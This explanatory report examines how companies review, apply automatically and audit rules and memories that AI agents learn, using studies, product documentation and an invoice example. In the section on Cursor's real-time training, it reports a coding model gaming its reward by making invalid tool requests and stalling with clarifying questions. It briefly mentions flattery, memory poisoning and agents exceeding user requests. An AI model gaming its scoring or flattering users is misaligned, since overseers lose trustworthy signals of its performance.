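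The faulty invoice rule is a defect of this kind, because it handles the plumber's bill correctly and looks finished. With a 39% catch rate, review would reduce the share of faulty rules from 10% to 6.3%. Skill and time both seem to matter. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so the gap doesn't show that slower reading alone would have caught more defects.

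Bad advice did less harm to experts who had already made their own judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, while correct advice corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. A reviewer of learned rules could likewise decide how to handle a few invoices before seeing the proposed rule.

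Experts also seem less prone to automation bias when the task is part of their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did a task from their own jobs. Someone who handles payments should therefore review a payment rule.

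Reviewers can also be too suspicious. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public identified something themselves before receiving an AI system's advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who disliked AI changed more correct suggestions when checking AI-generated labels, but were still more accurate overall because they left fewer errors in place. In a review queue, the equivalent would be rejecting some good rules but stopping more bad ones.

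### Guidance written by people and by models

Comparisons of human-written and model-written instructions test the effect of authorship, so they don't show whether human approval works. A reviewer who approves a model's draft unchanged adds none of the knowledge that an expert would put into a skill by writing it.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, science and software, with and without skills that people had selected. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In three of these combinations, agents also tried the tasks after writing their own skills, and their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills.

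Some of that loss came from confidently wrong instructions, which a reviewer might have caught. But agents also failed to find skills they had written, and writing them took effort that could have gone into the task. The gain from human-selected skills may also be larger than usual, because the benchmark's organisers rejected tasks where the conditions made no measurable difference.

The advantage is smaller for AGENTS.md files, which give coding agents standing instructions for a software project. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Agents did significantly better with files written by developers than with model-written ones ($p = 0.038$), but their results with either kind did not differ significantly from their results with no file, and both kinds raised costs. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better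 AI Data Scientists?* (2026) likewise found no significant benefit from model-written skills in 56 data-science tasks.

Models write much better guidance when a system tests their drafts and has them try again. In *SkillRevise* (2026), first drafts reduced the number of tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 solved from 55 to 47 out of 206. After three rounds of revision based on records of earlier attempts, another model, GPT-5.5, solved 53 of 86 tasks, up from 31 without skills. *Skill∞* (2026) reports these success rates on SkillsBench tasks:

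| Skill the agent used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by a model without this optimisation | 42.9% |
| Selected by people | 56.4% |
| Optimised automatically by Skill∞ | 60.7% |

Human authors also make mistakes. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) found that some human-written skills explained things the agents could already do and missed what made the task hard. These comparisons support testing every rule, whoever wrote it, more than they support requiring a person's approval.

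Reviewers should be especially wary of approving a tidier version of something that already works. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) found that agents succeeded on 42.5% of attempts with the original skills and on 29% to 38% with versions that models had rewritten. The study used only 40 tasks, so some of the drop could be chance, but a reviewer comparing the old and new text would not have seen it.

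### When proposals arrive faster than people can read them

If each of the invoice company's 40 offices produces three proposals a day, the review queue receives 120. At four minutes each, one person needs eight hours to read them, without breaks or other work. If 10% are faulty and the reviewer catches 70% of those, 3.6 faulty rules enter the store each day, or 72 in 20 working days.

When $a$ proposals arrive each day and reviewers can handle at most $m$, with $a > m$, the backlog after $t$ days is

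$$(a-m)t.$$

If each office sent a fourth proposal each day, 160 would arrive daily and the backlog would grow by 40 a day. After 20 working days, 800 proposals would be waiting, nearly seven days of work. The reviewer could keep up by spending three minutes on each proposal instead of four, but would probably catch a smaller share of the bad changes. If a proper check took 10.8 minutes, the average in Dissanayake and colleagues' successful cases, one person could do only 44 a day.

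In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code their agents produced. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

### Giving reviewers fewer and clearer decisions

The simplest way to shorten the queue is to stop asking for approval of changes that can do little harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic reduced permission requests by 84% by letting its coding agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can affect. The invoice company could similarly skip approval for changes that affect only one office and involve no payments, such as a date format. Some developers in the MemoSync trial also wanted fewer confirmations, and one thought that a preference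 the developer had just stated outright should be saved to memory without confirmation.

Combining many proposals into one request is less promising. It reduces clicks, but a batch of 20 rules still requires 20 judgements. In the survey of 203 developers, 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. Batches make more sense when proposals overlap, such as when several offices want different rules about burst pipes and the reviewer needs to see them together.

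Fewer approval requests don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant during a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

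| When the assistant asked | Requests per person | Excess actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 18 | 40% |
| When an AI model thought it necessary | 10 | 46% |
| According to the user's standing rules | 10.9 | 67% |

The AI model sorted the actions well, removing eight harmless requests and passing all seven excess actions to the user, but people still approved nearly half of the excess actions. Users who wrote standing rules mostly chose "ask me", then approved 67% of the excess actions they were asked about. That rate isn't directly comparable with the others, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests. Users with standing rules felt just as much in control as people who decided every action, but they stopped only 40% of excess actions, compared with 60%, even counting the actions their rules blocked automatically.

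Sorting by risk is still worthwhile because it leaves reviewers more time for the proposals that matter. Software should sort proposals by fixed criteria, such as how many offices a rule affects and whether it changes payments. Relying on each reviewer's sense of danger would be unwise, since developers of safety-critical systems reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Names and descriptions can mislead software too. When Yan used a model to classify tools from their descriptions and then simulated a ban on each type of action, the bans missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped.

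None of these studies tested whether reviewers catch more faulty rules when they see the affected cases, but indirect evidence suggests they would. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval request contributed to the problem by showing a command without its effects on the files. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve four risky types of action without reading them, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

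Explanations help reviewers less reliably. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites some research in which explanations made people rely too heavily on AI, and other research in which they reduced over-reliance because checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. If a rule would let through 15 invoices a month in one office, a list of them makes the rule easy to check because the clerk can open any invoice, while a fluent paragraph about why the rule is sensible mostly makes it easier to agree with.

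### Second approvers and planted errors

If two reviewers each catch 70% of faulty rules and their mistakes are independent, only 0.9 of the original 10 faulty rules would get past both, leaving a fault rate of 1.0%. But if both read the same sentence on the same screen and neither knows about the burst pipe, the second may miss everything the first missed. The second reviewer also has to read 93 of every 100 proposals, which nearly doubles the work, so the extra review is more worthwhile if that person has different information.

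Planting known errors in the review queue could help keep reviewers alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are small, and across the whole experiment people did no better after an obvious failure than before one. If the effect is real, it wears off so quickly that a company would need to plant errors very often. Detection rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed, although practice could explain the increase.

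Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring how often a company's own reviewers catch bad changes. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. At two planted errors per working day, the test would take five weeks. The errors have to resemble real ones, since a reviewer who spots an absurd rule may still accept a plausible one. Software must discard every planted rule, even if the reviewer approves it.

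### AI reviewers

Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its experiment, or 89%, and did as well late in a session as early on. Anthropic also examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so other differences between the two sets of sessions may explain part of the gap.

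In the same experiment, requiring both a human and the AI reviewer to approve each command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The human testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the AI reviewer allowed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. People and the AI reviewer tended to miss the same commands, so multiplying their separate miss rates would overstate the protection.

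Learned rules are harder to judge than these commands, which were obviously dangerous. In *EvoSpatial* (2026), a model that judged proposed skills agreed with people on 84% of them and accepted 9% of unsupported applications. When asked again, it gave the same verdict 90% of the time, so a repeat check would rarely correct a mistake. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a system that stores a lesson only if two AI reviewers accept it. How much the second reviewer helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes.

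An AI reviewer can also favour changes that match its own preferences. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash graded work done with a vague skill, then revised the skill to address its own criticisms. When the same model graded the results, the revised skill scored 0.85 and an expert's version scored 0.82. When a different model graded them, the revised skill scored 0.74 and the expert's 0.78. These differences are too small to show which skill was better, but part of the improvement may have come from fitting the skill to one grader's preferences. Using a different model for the final review would reduce this risk.

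Using a different model doesn't help if the reviewer and the proposer lack the same fact. The invoice agent's record of the plumber's bill didn't mention the emergency, so an AI reviewer reading that record wouldn't know about it. The operator of the trading agent AllPath likewise vetoed two proposals for a reason that wasn't in them. An AI reviewer could still notice that the invoice record gives no reason for accepting the bill, and ask the clerk for one before the rule proceeds.

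## Which products ask first, and the case for applying changes automatically

Of nine AI products on sale in late 2026 that learn in use, three ask before applying what they learn, and six let at least some changes take effect without anyone approving them. This gives little support to the common claim that companies usually hold learned changes for human review. The nine aren't a random sample, but the six include ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, so most people who use an AI product that learns are probably using one that doesn't always ask.

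### Products that wait for approval

At Nanonets, every new rule for a document-processing agent starts as a draft, even if a user wrote it, and the agent doesn't apply it until somebody approves it. Nanonets also tells customers to review their active rules regularly, because approval limits and document layouts change and an agent may start applying an old rule in the wrong place.

Decagon sells customer-service agents. *Introducing Duet Autopilot* (Jiang, 2026) describes a second agent that studies those agents' conversations and proposes changes to their procedures. It tests each proposal on the conversation that revealed the problem and on hundreds of others, and revises it until the tests pass. A reviewer then sees the problem, the exact changes and the test results. No change reaches customers without approval, and a company can put some procedures off limits.

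Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, answers from a company's help articles. Sher's *Use AI-powered content recommendations to improve Fin* explains that the software compares conversations Fin failed to resolve with successful answers from human staff, then suggests new or edited text. The reviewer can open the conversations behind each suggestion. Suggestions expire if nobody reviews them within four weeks.

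Asking for approval first doesn't guarantee careful review. In Jiang's *Autopilot in production* (2026), a manager at one Decagon customer reports accepting "almost 100%" of the suggestions. A team that accepts 99 of 100 proposals has caught at most one faulty proposal, which is fine only if faults are that rare. Decagon also found that 85% of accepted changes were still in place after 30 days. But a faulty change can last that long too, as the invoice rule did when nobody noticed it from March until June.

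The pressure to review less is growing. Autopilot now makes more than half of all edits to Decagon customers' procedures and tools, according to the company's *The new human agent working model*. Jiang expects people to spend less time judging individual changes and more time setting objectives and limits in advance.

### Products that apply changes at once

CodeRabbit comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. If a developer replies that the team handles errors differently, CodeRabbit can save that preference, and it says so in its reply. By default, the preference takes effect immediately. An administrator can delay preferences that come from chat by 1 to 30 days, but CodeRabbit then approves any that nobody has rejected, whereas Fin doesn't apply a change unless somebody approves it. CodeRabbit's delay therefore protects a company only if somebody reviews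 the pending preferences.

As another safeguard, CodeRabbit's hosted version applies a preference learned from an open pull request only to that pull request until the team merges it into the project. Merging is a rough form of approval, because the developers have accepted the work that the preference came from but not necessarily the preference itself. After the merge, private projects share preferences across the whole organisation by default. CodeRabbit advises companies whose projects follow different conventions to narrow that scope.

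Cursor's Bugbot, a competing code reviewer, activates its own rules. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* describes how Bugbot drafts them from developers' reactions and replies, and from problems that human reviewers caught but Bugbot missed. Bugbot evaluates each draft against new pull requests, starts using it once enough evidence accumulates, and switches it off if responses turn consistently negative. Cursor announced this process in April 2026 in *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*.

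By then, more than 110,000 projects had turned the feature on and Bugbot had generated more than 44,000 rules, or about 0.4 per project. The objection that people could never review so many changes is therefore weak here. A busy project may have many more rules than average, but most teams could read theirs in minutes. In a post on Cursor's forum, *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, a customer asks for a way to review them through a pull request. The learned rules exist only in Cursor's dashboard, without version history, and can conflict with rules the team has already agreed on.

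Agents on Anthropic's platform write directly to their memory stores. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warns that this makes agents vulnerable to memory poisoning if they read untrusted text. A company can instead make a store read-only, and it could build an approval gate by having each office's agent write to its own store and read a shared one that only a reviewer can change. Dreaming can also update a store without review, if the customer chooses.

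Claude Code also takes notes by default. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes instructions that people write from notes that Claude writes for itself, such as how to build the program or what solved an earlier bug. Claude decides what is worth saving. The notes stay in a folder on the user's computer, so a bad note affects only one person's work on one project.

Consumer assistants work similarly. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A post on OpenAI's forum, *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, says that the current system updates memories automatically and that the summary users see may leave some out. Someone who checks the whole summary could still miss a false memory. Mistral AI's assistant, Vibe, saves some details when users ask and others on its own.

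OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes memories in the background, and OpenAI's *Memories* describes the resulting files as generated material that users shouldn't rely on editing by hand. OpenAI offers a setting that stops Codex from learning from conversations that involved web searches or outside tools. This reduces the risk of memory poisoning without requiring a reviewer, but it also stops Codex from learning anything useful from those conversations.

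| Product | What it learns | Scope | Default | Log | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanonets | Rules for processing documents | One vendor or document type, or every task | Ask | List of rules with scope and status | Withhold approval, review active rules |
| Decagon's Duet Autopilot | Customer-service procedures | One company's agent | Ask | Versions with exact changes and test results | Refuse or revise before release |
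| Intercom's Fin | Help articles and short answers | One company's customers | Ask | Conversations behind each suggestion | Edit or delete the text |
| CodeRabbit | Code-review preferences | One project or the organisation | Apply, with optional delay | Source, author and last use | Edit or delete |
| Cursor's Bugbot | Code-review rules | Projects that turn learning on | Apply once evidence accumulates | Rules in a dashboard | Edit or delete, automatic switch-off |
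| GitHub Copilot Memory | Facts about code, user preferences | A project's users, or one user | Apply, with a check at use | Code or quotations behind each entry | Delete, automatic after 28 unused days |
| Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents | Any notes the agent writes | Every session that uses the store | Apply | Every version, with the session behind it | Return to an earlier version |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Notes on a project and its user | One project on one computer | Apply | Files on the computer | Edit or delete the files |
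| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Details about the user | One user | Apply | Summary that may be incomplete | Change or remove entries |

All three products that ask first handle business processes, where a bad change can reach customers or payments. Most of the others serve individuals and programmers, who often see the effects of a bad memory soon and can correct it. How widely a change applies explains less well which products ask, since CodeRabbit shares preferences across an organisation without asking, while Nanonets asks about a date format for a single vendor.

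Some companies ask for consent to learning as a whole, including lessons the system has not yet written. Individual subscribers had to opt in to Copilot Memory until GitHub announced the change in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*. For business customers, an administrator must still turn it on, and GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026) describes tools that let administrators export and delete employees' stored preferences in bulk.

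When Copilot does ask permission to save something, the request now shows whether the entry will affect only that user or everyone on the project, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*. Other products should copy this. The clerk might have hesitated if told that the new rule would apply in all 40 offices.

### Checking a memory when the agent uses it

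Copilot Memory is the strongest case for applying changes automatically, because the agent checks each memory before using it. In GitHub's example, an agent notices that a version number must match across three files, and saves that fact with a reason and the exact lines of code that support it. When another agent starts work on the project, the software adds the most recent memories to its input and instructs it to check the cited lines before relying on a memory. If the code contradicts the memory, the agent should save a corrected version. If the memory is accurate and useful, it should save it again, which renews the memory's date.

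GitHub considered a separate service to clean up memories in the background, but expected it to be complicated and expensive. Agents would still have had to check memories when using them. Facts about code are hard to discover but easy to verify, and an agent can open three files very quickly.

Unlike an approval gate, this design can catch a memory that was correct when the agent saved it but has since become outdated. It also lets GitHub keep memories from abandoned work, since an agent should ignore them unless the current code supports them. Only activity by people with permission to change the project can create these shared facts, which stay within that project.

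GitHub tested the defence by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents found the contradictions and corrected the memories in every case. GitHub doesn't give the number of cases, and these memories were easy to catch because the cited code didn't support them. A harder test would plant memories that accurately cite flawed code. If three files contain the same security flaw, a memory that cites them and recommends the flawed pattern would pass the check.

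The check in the design GitHub describes also depends on a language model following an instruction. Agent Gym avoids this weakness by running its checks in ordinary code.

The memories do seem to help. GitHub ran A/B tests comparing agents with and without them:

| Measure | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's pull requests that developers merged | 90% | 83% |
| Positive feedback on code-review comments | 77% | 75% |

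GitHub reports a p-value below 0.00001 for both differences, so chance is unlikely to explain them. A two-point gap would need roughly 18,000 independent ratings in each group to reach that level. In a separate test on past pull requests, GitHub deliberately included many memories from abandoned work. Memory still raised the code reviewer's precision (the share of its findings that were right) by 3% and its recall (the share of problems it found) by 4%.

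But neither group in the A/B tests used memories that a person had approved. The results show that memory with automatic checks beats no memory, but not whether human approval would have made the memory better or worse. Merging is also an imperfect measure of quality, since developers sometimes merge faulty code.

The method works less well for personal preferences. Copilot can't confirm from code that a user likes short explanations, so it cites the user's own words where it can and, according to GitHub, "uses its best judgment" about whether the preference still applies.

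Many business rules are closer to preferences than to facts about code. The invoice agent could check a supplier's account number against the supplier's records, much as Copilot checks a version number, but the rule about missing forms is harder to check. If the agent cited past payments, they would support the rule, because the agent has been accepting 600 such invoices a month. Checking the rule against the written policy would expose the fault, but it would also reject a sensible exception for emergencies, since the policy requires the form for every repair. Somebody with authority has to decide whether the policy should have an exception.

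Deleting entries after 28 days without use also works well for coding facts but less well for the invoice company. The timer can restart whenever Copilot successfully checks and uses an entry, so a faulty rule that matches 600 invoices a month would never expire. A correct rule about annual tax forms would disappear long before anyone needed it again.

### What companies gain by not waiting

A good lesson has no value while it waits for review. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that the Japanese company Rakuten cut first-pass errors by 97%, costs by 27% and response times by 34% with agents that learn from every session. Wisedocs sped up document verification by 30%. According to Anthropic, the legal AI company Harvey completed about six times as many tasks in its own tests when it used dreaming.

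Anthropic published these results to sell the product and gave few details. Harvey's agents could improve sixfold only if they had been completing less than about 17% of the tasks, so dreaming may have removed a few obstacles that blocked most tasks, such as trouble with a file type. No customer reported comparing automatic changes with human-approved ones.

OpenAI also uses the name "dreaming" for the process that builds ChatGPT's memories in the background. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's figures, in which factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and success in following users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. Automatic memory is improving, but ChatGPT still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests.

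Tablan and colleagues' experiment with simulated bank customers is better evidence because it had a control group. It also illustrates how waiting for approval can delay improvements. The agents could write a rule after every conversation, up to 388 in a run. A person spending four minutes reviewing each rule would need about 26 hours, and a rule awaiting review couldn't have helped with the next attempt at the same task.

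The experimenters relied on limits that software could enforce. Agents could save a lesson only after the conversation had ended and feedback had arrived, so they couldn't store a confident mistake halfway through. If they failed and received no correction, they could record what to avoid but not what the right action would have been. A program checked that each rule reproduced the important values exactly.

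The agents usually retained what they learned. When an agent using Mistral Large solved a task with only right-or-wrong feedback, it solved the task again on the next attempt 88% of the time. The rate was 65% for Mistral Large with corrections and 83% for Claude Sonnet 5 with corrections. The new rules did little visible damage to existing abilities. The Mistral control solved 13 tasks at least once, and the two learning agents solved 11 and 10 of those, a loss that random variation could explain.

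Sharing lessons between models also worked. Mistral succeeded on 6.4% of attempts without memory, 17.0% while learning from corrections, and 28.9% when it could read the finished store of lessons that Claude had built. Even Claude, a much stronger model, improved from 24.8% to 31.4% by reading Mistral's store. Restricting each lesson to the agent that learned it would have prevented these gains.

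Tablan and colleagues ran each version of the experiment only once, on one set of tasks, and gave the agents the same tasks repeatedly. They also did not study noisy feedback, which is the main reason for having a reviewer. Their results support automatic learning where a company can reliably tell whether a task succeeded, for instance by checking a payment against a bank record.

### New weights every few hours

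Cursor goes further and changes a model's weights in response to what users do. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a process from March 2026 that can release a new version of the company's coding model as often as every five hours. RL, or reinforcement learning, adjusts a model to earn higher scores. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from users' interactions with the current version. It converts users' responses into scores and uses them to adjust all the weights. It then tests the new version on sets of tasks, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if it finds no significant drop in performance.

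Composer could not use an approval gate like the one Nanonets uses, because nobody can read the new weights and the next version could be ready five hours later. Its safeguards are acceptance tests before release and monitoring afterwards. In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Cursor trains its code-completion model, Tab, even faster, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

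Composer also learned to exploit its scoring. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool request. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, which spared it a bad score. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the scoring before the model stopped making many necessary edits.

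Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each trick a model uses to raise its score exposes a flaw that can be fixed. This is true only if the score reflects what users need. The ChatGPT update that flattered people, for example, was trained partly on users' ratings. Cursor has an advantage because bad code often fails visibly.

### When review is worth its cost

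A company can compare the cost of review with the loss it prevents. Let $p$ be the chance that a proposed change is faulty, $d$ the chance that a reviewer catches it if so, and $L$ the loss if nobody does. Review then prevents an expected loss of $pdL$. It costs $c$ in the reviewer's time, and each good change loses some value $w$ while it waits. Review pays when

$$pdL > c + (1-p)w.$$

In an example with invented figures, the invoice company has $p = 0.1$, $d = 0.7$ and $c = \$10$. For a rule that affects one office, $L = \$120$, assuming the company loses $10 on each of 12 wrongly accepted invoices, and $w = \$1$. For a rule that affects all 40 offices, $L = \$4{,}800$ and $w = \$40$.

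| Scope | Loss prevented, $pdL$ | Cost of review, $c+(1-p)w$ | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office | $8.40 | $10.90 | No |
| 40 offices | $336 | $46 | Yes |

The reviewer still reads the shared rule only once, so the fixed cost per office falls from $10 to 25 cents. With these figures, review is worth its cost once at least two offices share a rule.

The result depends heavily on the reviewer's catch rate. The next table changes only that rate and keeps the other invented figures the same. The three lower rates come from the experiments on hidden code defects and dangerous commands, so they are only rough guides to how well people would review rules.

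| Catch rate | Smallest number of offices for which review pays |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2 |
| 39% | 3 |
| 13.6% | 14 |
| 5% | None |

At a catch rate of 5%, review prevents an expected loss of 60 cents per office but costs 90 cents per office in delay alone. The total net loss grows as more offices share the rule. A company with tired, inattentive reviewers would do better to apply changes immediately and spend the money on tests.

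Good automatic checks also weaken the case for review. Suppose a check like Copilot's removes 90% of faulty rules and no good ones, so that about 1.1% of the remaining rules are faulty. Reviewing a rule shared by 40 offices would then cost about $50 and prevent an expected loss of about $37. This is the best argument for GitHub's approach, but it depends on having something reliable to check against. The calculation leaves out good rules that a reviewer rejects by mistake, which would weaken the case for review further.

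Salesforce's *Toward Self-Improving Agents* proposes a simpler threshold based on the number of agents. It recommends manual approval for one or two agents and considers "governed autonomy", meaning automatic changes within set limits, essential for 10 to 100. The company, which handles more than 11 million agent calls a day, argues that no team could fix every recurring failure by hand. It also warns that a bad measure of success can make a bad change permanent, for example if an agent learns to close cases quickly without resolving them.

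The value of reviewing a rule depends on whether agents share rules, so counting agents is misleading. If 40 agents each learn their own rules, the company has 40 times as many proposals to review and each review helps only one agent, so Salesforce's advice is sensible. If they share one store, each approval protects all 40, and the company has more reason to review a rule than it would with a single agent.

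## Audit trails: tracing a decision back to what was learned

Some faulty rules will get into use even if a company reviews them first. When an agent makes a bad payment, whoever investigates needs to know which learned changes influenced the decision and where each one came from. They can find the first in a read log, which records the stored text in the agent's context at each step, and the second in a write log, which records every addition, edit and deletion in the memory store.

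Tracing an agent's decision back to what it learned takes both a write log and a read log. The write log records everything the agent has learned and who approved it, but not which rules were in its context when it paid a particular invoice. The read log records those rules, but not who approved them. The software has to keep both logs from the start, because nobody can reliably reconstruct months later which rules the agent was using.

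### What the logs should contain

Suppose the agent asked the clerk to approve its rule about repair invoices, and the clerk did. The write log could then contain this record:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Rule 212, version 1 |
| Old text | None |
| New text | Accept repair invoices without a work authorization form |
| Source session | Plumber's bill, office 17 |
| Parent entries | None |
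| Proposer | The invoice agent |
| Approver | The clerk in office 17 |
| Tests passed | The plumber's bill |
| Scope | All 40 offices |
| Time | Proposed 10 March at 9:12, approved at 9:14 |

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a similar record designed for security. The record lists each entry's writer, the time it was written and its parent entries, with an estimate of how strongly each parent influenced it. It also stores hashes of the source data and of the model's input. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data. In practice, any change to the data changes the code, so an auditor can confirm that a saved invoice is the same one the agent read.

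The read log should record the task, the time, the model version and the exact text of each entry the agent received. The text matters because software sometimes cuts off the end of a long entry, and an identifier alone wouldn't show that. If a rule ends with "but only if the repair was an emergency" and the software drops those words, the agent receives a bad rule even though the stored one is good. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) avoids this problem by recording each request as it goes to the model. The recorder also captures text that the agent's software inserts into a request but doesn't save in its own history.

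### Following one payment

In June, an auditor questions a $480 payment for replacing a tap, because nobody authorised the work. With both logs, the auditor can trace it in three steps:

1. The read log lists four entries that the agent had in view when it accepted the invoice. Three are routine facts about the supplier. The fourth is version 1 of rule 212.
2. The write log shows that the agent proposed the rule on 10 March and that a clerk in office 17 approved it two minutes later, for all 40 offices. The only test was the plumber's bill.
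3. The source session shows the clerk accepting that bill without a form. It gives no reason, but the auditor now knows whom to ask, and the clerk remembers the burst pipe.

Besides the bad rule, the trace shows that one clerk was able to approve a payment policy for 39 other offices, and that the only test could not have exposed the missing condition. If the company only deletes the rule, the next bad rule can get through in the same way.

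The auditor can also search forwards from rule 212. The read log lists 1,800 repair invoices that the agent accepted without a form while the rule was in view, and somebody has to separate the 360 real emergencies from the 1,440 mistakes. A search for repair invoices without forms would also find most of these, but it would miss cases where the agent applied the rule too broadly, for example to a new boiler that it mistook for a repair. The parent field identifies any later rules that the agent derived from rule 212. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes software that uses such links to repair the effects of a faulty memory.

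*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's platform for business assistants. An assistant tried to submit an expense claim before converting the receipt to an accepted format, so it called the submission tool twice. The system drew a guideline from this. On a later claim for a different employee, the assistant retrieved the guideline, converted the receipt and submitted once. Someone comparing the two traces can follow the guideline from the mistake that produced it to the task that used it.

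### Memory versions in Claude

Every change to a memory on Anthropic's agent platform creates a new version. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, only redaction can alter a version afterwards. Each version records when the change was made, who made it, and whether it created, modified or deleted the memory. The change may come from an agent's session, a user, a program with its own account or the holder of an access key. Deleting a memory leaves its versions in place.

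Reads and writes also appear among each session's events, so a company has the material for both logs but must connect them itself. If approvals and tests happen in its own software, it must record those too. When an agent makes a change, the version records the session but not the person who started it. The company has to look that person up through the session, which somebody may have since deleted.

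Anthropic keeps each version for at least 30 days and always keeps the most recent versions, regardless of age. If nobody had edited rule 212 since March, its first version would probably still exist in June. If agents had reworded it every week, the first version, which is the one that leads to the clerk, could be gone. Anthropic advises customers who need a longer history to export the versions. The invoice company should do this routinely, since it took three months to notice the fault.

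### Tracing a chain of shared memories

There is often more behind a rule than one clerk's decision. One agent may record an observation, a second may infer a cause, and a third may write a procedure based on it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) calls it "provenance collapse" when agents retrieve a fact that nobody can trace to its origin.

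Their memory service, MemClaw, is meant to prevent this. The design gives each entry one of four scopes: a single agent, a team, the whole customer organisation, or a restricted group set by policy. Each entry also records its writer, its source system, the entries it came from and any later changes. These links form a provenance graph, which software can follow from any entry back to its origin.

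To test the links, Margalit and colleagues wrote 50 chains of four entries about invented technical incidents. Each chain ran from an observation to a hypothesis, a fix and a check that the fix worked. Starting from the last entry, their software rebuilt all 50 chains and identified the correct writer of each entry. Fetching one entry took a median of 291 milliseconds, so an auditor could trace a whole chain in just over a second.

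The test program supplied the parent links, so the result shows that the service preserves the links it receives, but not that agents correctly identify what their entries are based on. The experimenters also had to slow the program down because MemClaw accepts at most ten writes a second from one customer, and in earlier runs a single rejected write had cut off the rest of its chain.

In another experiment, agents wrote contradictory facts. The service rejected 206 of 400 entries as near-duplicates before its contradiction detector could examine them, partly because the test sentences were repetitive. In all 90 cases where it accepted both entries, it correctly marked the older one as outdated. "Repair invoices need the form" and "repair invoices don't need the form" have nearly identical wording, so an office's attempt to correct a faulty rule could be discarded as a duplicate. A company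 should also log rejected writes so that the audit trail shows these attempted corrections.

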